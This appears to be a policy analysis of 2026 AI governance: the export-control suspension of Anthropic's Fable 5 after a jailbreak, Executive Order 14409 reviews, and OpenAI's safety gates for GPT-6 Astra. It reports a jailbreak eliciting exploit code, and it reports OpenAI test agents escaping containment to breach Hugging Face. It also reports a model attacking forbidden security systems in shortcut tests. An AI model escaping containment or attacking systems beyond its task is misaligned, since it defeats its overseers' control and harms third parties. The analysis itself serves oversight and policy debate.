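Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the jailbreak was narrow. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

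If those results are right, the order kept very little from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used Kimi instead. But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, and a more determined attacker might have got further with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but outsiders can't check this without the technique and the model as it stood on 12 June. Anthropic's fuller account is also somewhat less reassuring than its first statement, which did not mention the exploit code.

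One outside expert who read Amazon's report, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Her opinion deserves weight because she is a professional security researcher, though Anthropic showed her the report.

The government has not published its technical evidence. On 18 June members of the House of Representatives asked for the order's factual basis and the technical evaluation behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five weeks later Rasser wrote that it was still unclear what the technical details were or whether any third party had validated them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked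 group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

The Commerce Department's own testers may have disagreed with the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company strengthened them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the order looks like a false alarm.

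Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. It also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon. Girnus has a point, because officials who had believed Anthropic's warnings in April had reason to worry when somebody got past the new safeguards.

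### Whether using a hosted model is an export

US export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

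Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that could reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. This regulation had never before been used to bar every foreigner.

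A foreign user of a hosted model sees only its answers, and it is also doubtful that this counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 the department said potential access to a technology was not a release of it. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry has long relied. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its supporters did not think the department already had this power.

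The government could answer that heavy use of a model eventually amounts to a transfer, because a user can send it a very large number of questions and train a copy on the replies. This is known as distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of it. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. The rule on exports to foreigners inside the United States exempts the running version, even though someone could reconstruct the source code from it with enough work.

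Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers a better argument for the government. A model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. On this theory, the department could restrict dangerous answers, but it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters failed.

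In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case that if a jailbreak may give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access at once and settle the technical merits later. This is reasonable when a few days could matter, but it doesn't help with the legal problem, because an emergency does not turn a service into an export.

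On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued to have the order annulled, arguing that no existing export classification covered cloud-hosted models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. That claim is hard to take at face value because Legion had been able to buy Fable 5 for only three days. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after the government rescinded the order. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful, and the department could issue a similar order to another developer.

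### How often safeguards stop harmless requests

A classifier can make the same two errors as a release reviewer, but on individual requests. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct triggers, so the share of sessions with a false alarm is lower, but probably not much lower, because few users are attackers. Suppose the classifiers trigger in 5% of a million sessions, one session in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifiers catch every attacker. They would reroute 50,000 sessions, of which 49,000, or 98%, would belong to people who meant no harm.

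Anthropic accepted many of these errors on purpose. It trains the classifiers with a "safety margin", so that they also block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. A wider margin stops more attackers but also blocks more ordinary users, and Fable 5's was the widest Anthropic had used. Each error does fairly little harm, since the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is also a capable model.

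The classifiers also affect some users much more than the average user. Someone who uses Fable 5 to draft contracts may never trigger one, while at launch a biologist lost the model's help with most requests in their field. Security professionals were similarly affected. In the models' system card, a document describing their tests, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers kept passing the work to Opus 4.8. Defenders outside Glasswing therefore gained little from the new model in cybersecurity, where its abilities had grown so much.

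The order led to stricter safeguards. To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the new classifier prevents little real misuse and hinders many programmers.

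Anthropic has since loosened some of its safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the biology classifier now flags far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model, hands cyber requests to an older model less often than Fable 5 does. A developer hears from annoyed customers every day, so it has a stronger reason to correct false alarms than a government office does.

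### A common scale for jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June was about how severe the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no shared way to measure that. In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to find its level.

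| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | other available tools can do the same | it greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | it works on a single vulnerability | it works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | an attack still takes skill and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | finding it takes months of specialist work | the technique is already public |

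If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before that would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity therefore depends on which other tools exist at the time, so an assessor may have to lower a rating as those tools improve.

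By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would be a CJS-0, since much weaker models could do the same work. Sacks's description of a cyber weapon would put it near the top of the scale. The scale would have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain, though it would not have settled the dispute. Testers can measure capability gain by giving the same tasks to other models. The draft also allows an assessor to raise a level when the scores understate the danger, such as when a technique could achieve more than its first users did with it.

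The scale's main weakness is that developers are writing it and will presumably be the first to apply it. A company has an interest in a low score for a jailbreak of its own model, while a rival that reports the jailbreak may want a high one. An independent tester such as CAISI or AISI would need access to the technique and both models to check the result.

### Gains and losses

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and provide staff to help with the tests. It will quickly tell them about significant jailbreaks, put people and computing power into joint research, and work with other developers on a voluntary standard. Some of this was already happening. For example, the government had tested Fable 5 before its release. The promise to share jailbreaks quickly is probably the most useful, because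 in June officials heard about this jailbreak from Amazon.

The public lost access for 19 days to Fable 5, which Anthropic called the most capable model it had ever made generally available. Stripe, a payments company, had reported that in early testing Fable 5 took one day to do a software migration that would have taken a team more than two months. Customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, so they lost only what Fable 5 could do beyond that model, and few of them can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available.

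The shutdown of Mythos 5 is the hardest part of the order to justify. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but vetted partners were using Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, so the jailbreak gave them nothing new. The order still took the model away from them for at least two weeks. They could probably keep using Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks.

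The uncertainty created by the order may do more harm than the outage itself. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises clients to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of people who use AI. As Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, investors had to consider whether the government might shut down its best product again. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that developers may become less open with the government about their models. That would make later reviews worse, because reviewers depend on what developers tell them.

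Politicians abroad concluded that their countries should not rely on American models. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Rasser expects sudden shutdowns to push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. He wants Congress to set up a review agency. It's too early to say whether many customers will switch. Politicians who already wanted a national AI industry also had reason to play up the episode.

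Whether the order was justified depends on what officials could know at the time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a harmful model does damage equal to 1,000 days of its benefit. A 19-day shutdown is then worthwhile if its chance of preventing that damage is above 1.9%, and a three-day shutdown if the chance is above 0.3%. When officials had just received Amazon's warning and had no time to check it, they could reasonably have put the chance above both figures. But Anthropic told them on the first day that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked this within days. A short suspension of Fable 5 would therefore have been much easier to defend than one that lasted until the end of June.

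## Executive Order 14409 and the staggered release of GPT-5.6

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to let the government examine the most capable AI models before other people use them. Participation is voluntary, and officials had 60 days to work out how the reviews would run. Later in June, before the 60 days were up, they asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model, GPT-5.6, from most customers. OpenAI released it generally on 9 July. The White House finished the testing framework by the start of August but has kept it secret, so most developers have not seen the rules they may have to plan around.

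### What the order provides

The reviews set out in the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cover only a model's cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, must develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computers. After consulting other officials, the NSA director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days. They can also help the government choose trusted partners, who receive the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

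Developers do not need permission to release a model. The section on reviews ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause applies only to its own section, and another preserves all of agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to order the shutdown of Fable 5 ten days later.

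Two further provisions respond to problems that arose in Project Glasswing. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws and coordinates patches, and CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The order provides no new money for either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

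Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it "to other trusted partners", and the public usually gets it later still. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would get it 43 days after the government did. News reports, however, often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes access "for up to 30 days before release".

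| | Common reading | Text of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | day 0 | day 0 |
| Trusted partners get access | day 17 | day 30 |
| Public release | day 30 | day 43 |

The order sets no limit on the partner stage, which has lasted more than half a year for Claude Mythos Preview. It also has no rule for what happens if the testers need more than 30 days.

### The 90-day draft

An earlier draft of the order was much stricter. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the draft would have required developers to submit models for testing 90 days before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate them. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he was concerned that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". AI companies had argued that compulsory tests would disadvantage them against Chinese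 firms, which face no equivalent requirement. Trump signed the weaker version in private.

In a rough estimate using the invented numbers from the worked example at the start, extending the review from 30 to 90 days raises the break-even chance that a model is harmful from 5.9% to about 16%. Even if the extra time let reviewers catch every harmful model, the break-even chance would still be about 9.5%. The draft's critics therefore had a reasonable case against the length of the review, unless outsiders would have used the extra two months to prepare.

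They had a weaker case against making the review compulsory. Shortening the review reduces the delay for every model, but making it voluntary lets the developers most likely to cut corners skip it. The Congressional Research Service lists voluntary participation as a possible gap in coverage, along with a narrow definition of covered models and a review period too short to find the risks.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

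In late June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

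In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes an anonymous source who told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Altman accepted the request but objected to it as a precedent. He said OpenAI had told the government that this was "not our preferred long term model" and would work with officials on a more sustainable approach. The limited preview began on 26 June, and general release followed 13 days later.

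This was not the procedure in the order. The framework and the threshold for covered models were not due for another five weeks. The order also has developers and officials choose trusted partners together, but Altman described officials approving each customer.

The delay probably achieved little. Officials may have used the time to check OpenAI's safeguards, but there is no public account of what they tested or found. The approved customers could look for flaws in their own software, though those in Glasswing had been doing that with Mythos Preview since April. Thirteen days was also a short time for repairs. Open-source maintainers were patching about three of the flaws Anthropic had reported per day, so in that time they would have fixed roughly 40 of the several thousand outstanding. OpenAI also could not learn much about misuse from the preview, because vetted organisations are the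 customers least likely to attack anyone.

The delay also had only a small downside. With the same invented numbers as before, a 13-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of serious harm by at least 1.3 percentage points. The actual downside was smaller than those numbers assume, since approved customers already had the model and everyone else could use GPT-5.5. thezvi, who opposed the policy, thinks the first few weeks of such a process add little delay, because developers have other work to do before a launch anyway. He objects instead to officials deciding case by case who may use a model.

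Whether OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary depends on what would have happened if it had refused. The order did not require it to agree, but when Altman spoke to his staff, both Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had shut down two weeks earlier were still offline. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concludes that developers were probably complying because resisting would be worse for them. In August, five Democrats asked in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter which legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model and mention export controls as the alternative.

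OpenAI was legally allowed to decline the request, but calling its choice voluntary is misleading. A company can freely decline a request only if it doesn't expect to be punished for declining, and OpenAI had no such assurance in June. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened the company, and it may have wanted a cautious launch anyway, as it has used staged releases since GPT-2.

### The framework and its exemption for open-weight models

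On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The White House presented the framework privately to technology companies on 4 August.

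Most of what the public knows comes from leaks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. According to The Blaze (2026), three sources told Axios that developers host a model in a secure environment during its 30-day review and limit their own employees' use of it. The framework and the tests remain classified. These details are second-hand, and it is unclear how strict the limit on employees is. A strict limit could slow research as well as sales, because a developer could make little use of its newest model in building the next one.

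The framework exempts open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American developers about the exemption at the meeting on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported it separately in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

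If the aim is to prevent harm, the exemption gets the risk tiers backwards, because review before release matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The exemption matters mainly for American open-weight models, whose developers might have agreed to a review. It makes less difference for Chinese models. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer its unreleased models to the NSA, and once the weights are public, American testers can examine them without asking, as they did with GLM-5.2.

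National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, however, said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wants to support it. Supporters such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, say that open models improve security. Open-weight models also usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so defenders may already have encountered similar capabilities by the time an open version appears. This would not apply to an open-weight model that caught up with the best closed ones.

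Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release it. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. That law exempts properly classified information, so the suit may produce only parts of the text.

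The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). By early December, there was no sign that the White House had released it. Congress may obtain it before the public does. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House among the subjects that incoming committee chairs have promised to examine.

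### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold and avoid review. The questions may also reveal attack methods the NSA knows about, or show foreign governments which abilities American testers fail to measure. Developers benefit from some secrecy too, because they hand over unreleased products. The order promises to protect their confidential information and intellectual property, although the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting this information in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

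The government could disclose the review procedure and still keep its tests secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The NSA could similarly describe the kinds of cyber capability that lead to a review without publishing the tests. For now, a developer outside the small group that saw the framework cannot tell whether its model will qualify, when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or how to challenge a decision.

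This uncertainty adds to the cost of the delay. For example, a developer might have to reserve servers for a launch at $1 million a day. If it knows that a review will take 30 days, it can reserve them from day 30 and waste nothing. If it doesn't know whether there will be a review, it can either reserve them from day 0 and risk paying up to $30 million for servers it can't yet use, or reserve them from day 30 and lose a month of sales if there is no review. A large company can put idle servers to other uses, but a small one may have no other use for them.

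The order's threshold makes planning harder. Earlier rules and bills often set thresholds by the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. The order bases its threshold on what the model can do, which is a closer measure of the danger but becomes clear too late to help with planning. De Mooy proposes combining a public screen, which would tell developers early whether to expect a review, with classified tests that would determine whether one is required.

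Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House left most smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. In its letter, the coalition warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies under review come to shape the rules. A White House official told Politico that the administration was consulting "many more" companies than the three that had edited the draft. The damage is probably limited for now, because few small companies have models near the threshold and the exemption covers those that publish their weights, but it will grow as more companies approach the threshold.

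The public cannot judge whether the reviews work. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework to bank regulation, where auditors outside the banks need to know how the rules define a violation. De Mooy asks for annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided. Publishing those figures would reveal nothing about the tests. Without the figures, outsiders cannot estimate the delay the reviews cause or the number of false alarms.

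### Who would do the testing

CAISSI is the government body with the most public experience of testing models. It had examined Fable 5's safeguards and had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating back to the Biden administration. Yet the order does not mention it. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, the department's standards institute, which houses CAISSI.

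CAISI is also very small. It received $10 million in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican whose bill would give the centre $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, agrees that it could use more money, because skilled testers can earn much more in private companies.

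The centre has also changed directors quickly. In April the administration forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

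CAISSI also no longer publishes its assessments. Days after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop while they put the order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. OpenAI defended the centre in talks with the administration. The reports were still on hold in November, long after the framework was complete, so the pause has outlasted the reason officials gave for it.

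In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings or that the White House will soften them to please the industry. Others expect the centre to get more attention, and perhaps more money, from being closer to the president. Both could happen, but if nobody publishes the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered them.

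These figures do not measure the whole system's capacity, because the NSA is far larger and does not disclose how many people it assigns to testing models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. The federation proposes that research centres with long-term government funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The federation concedes that this step would lengthen the review.

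### Discretion, testing and China

Critics on the left and right object to how much the process depends on the choices of a few officials. thezvi welcomes the end of a policy of doing nothing, but calls having the White House decide case by case who gets access the wrong way to regulate. He expects Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI and thinks officials may use approvals as leverage in unrelated matters. Cairncross defends flexibility, and told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "be obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted.

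Cairncross is right about rules such as a fixed list of dangerous tasks, which would become outdated quickly, as a licensing rule for models of GPT-2's level would have. But a time limit, a duty to give reasons and an appeals process do not depend on how capable the models are. The government could publish these rules and still change its tests every month.

People who want more testing think the order asks too little of developers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who has introduced a bill for mandatory reviews, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The research centres that the federation proposes would mostly address the lack of clearances. The lack of capacity is harder to fix, because requiring every covered developer to submit its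 models would increase the caseload before the government had trained people to handle it. Testing methods are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, behave in the real world.

The most influential objection to any of this has been that it would help China. David Sacks has warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow the deployment of American models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made the threat more concrete in July when it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. By Moonshot's own account, the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it beat the best American models at some tasks, such as building the visible part of websites.

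How much a review matters in this race depends on the size of the American lead. thezvi puts the lead at about nine months, so a 30-day delay would use up 11% of it. If the lead is only four months, the lowest estimate for open-weight models, the delay would use up 25%. However, this is a lead in what customers can buy. The developer keeps training its next model during the review, so each release comes a month later but the delays do not add up across models. A strict limit on employees' use of new models would weaken this argument. Chinese developers that train on the answers of American models also have to wait for the release.

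Unpredictable decisions may help China more than a short review does. Like Rasser, the five senators fear that such decisions will push customers towards Chinese models. They cite a Chinese developer under US trade restrictions whose share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 shutdown, but this is weak evidence because other news may have moved the price. Their reasoning is still sound for businesses that build a model into their daily work. These businesses can plan for a launch that comes a month late, but not for a model that officials may withdraw three days after release.

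## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: a developer's internal safety gates

On 3 September 2026, eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. The government had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, but OpenAI attributed Astra's delays to its own safety review. The company stopped some work on the model in August and restricted its most dangerous abilities at launch. At the end of September, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wrote the rules for the review and judged whether its models met them.

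### From a capability finding to a decision

OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. It covers abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels of danger, High and Critical. The table gives the cyber definitions from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

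| Level | What the model can do | When OpenAI must have enough safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants | Before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | During development as well, even if it plans no release |

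A finding of High or Critical does not by itself stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must add safeguards until they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI makes that judgement. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads both, estimates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and could release a model against the group's advice. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

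### An attack by a model nobody planned to release

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers, in an environment it believed was closed off from the internet. Its AI agents got out and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on a closed environment alone to contain a highly capable model, and tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

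An internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so a review conducted only before public release, such as the one under Executive Order 14409, would not have examined it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have stopped the attack. OpenAI had not applied equally strong safeguards to its own testing, even though researchers often work with models that have not finished their safety training.

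In October the NSA, CISA and the US government's standards institute addressed part of this gap by publishing ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test AI agents. The practices include assessing the risks before a training run or evaluation, and starting only when the company's leaders accept those risks. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect the practices to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, which would give them some force in court.

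### Astra's 27 days of review

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed further pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error stage of training) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company did not restart it until 28 August.

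On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer it was running on.

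In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards strong enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting shortcuts that required attacking the surrounding security systems. With the product safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

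The refusal rate is a large improvement but would not be enough alone. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches accounts for repeated attempts, so the real chance should be lower. Its announcement does not give the success rate against all of these defences combined, which is the figure that matters most for a release decision.

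The review took 27 days from the first warning to the start of release, slightly less than the 30 days the executive order allows the government. It probably delayed Astra by less than 27 days, since the model was unfinished on 7 August. But the company announced its final finding of danger and its finding of adequate safeguards together, two days before launch, so outsiders had almost no time to question either.

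### One model, several levels of access

Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because one of its uses was dangerous. OpenAI instead released Astra for general work and restricted the dangerous use. OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak.

Whether Astra helps with a task depends on both the request and the person making it. An ordinary customer can use Astra to write software or analyse documents, but the model refuses advanced cyber requests, and classifiers check for any it misses. If OpenAI considers an account higher-risk, the model refuses a wider range of cyber help. A vetted defender with access to the Daybreak Blue tier can ask the same model to find a flaw and show how an attacker would exploit it. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes another option from August, a version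 of GPT-5.6 that refuses less often and is open only to approved users. OpenAI has a similar biology programme called Rosalind.

This arrangement puts risk tiers into a single product. A customer with a low-risk task gets the model at once without approval, while OpenAI vets only the few who need the risky functions. But the company has to recognise dangerous requests, including ones that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts. It also has to keep attackers from getting hold of approved accounts. A mistake in either would expose abilities that OpenAI rates as Critical.

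Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Long-running agents were among those at risk. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. When a program uses Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, the task just stops, so a company could lose a night's work to a false alarm. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted.

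Defenders also had to wait, because at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release began, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents, which it lists among its *Safety* posts.

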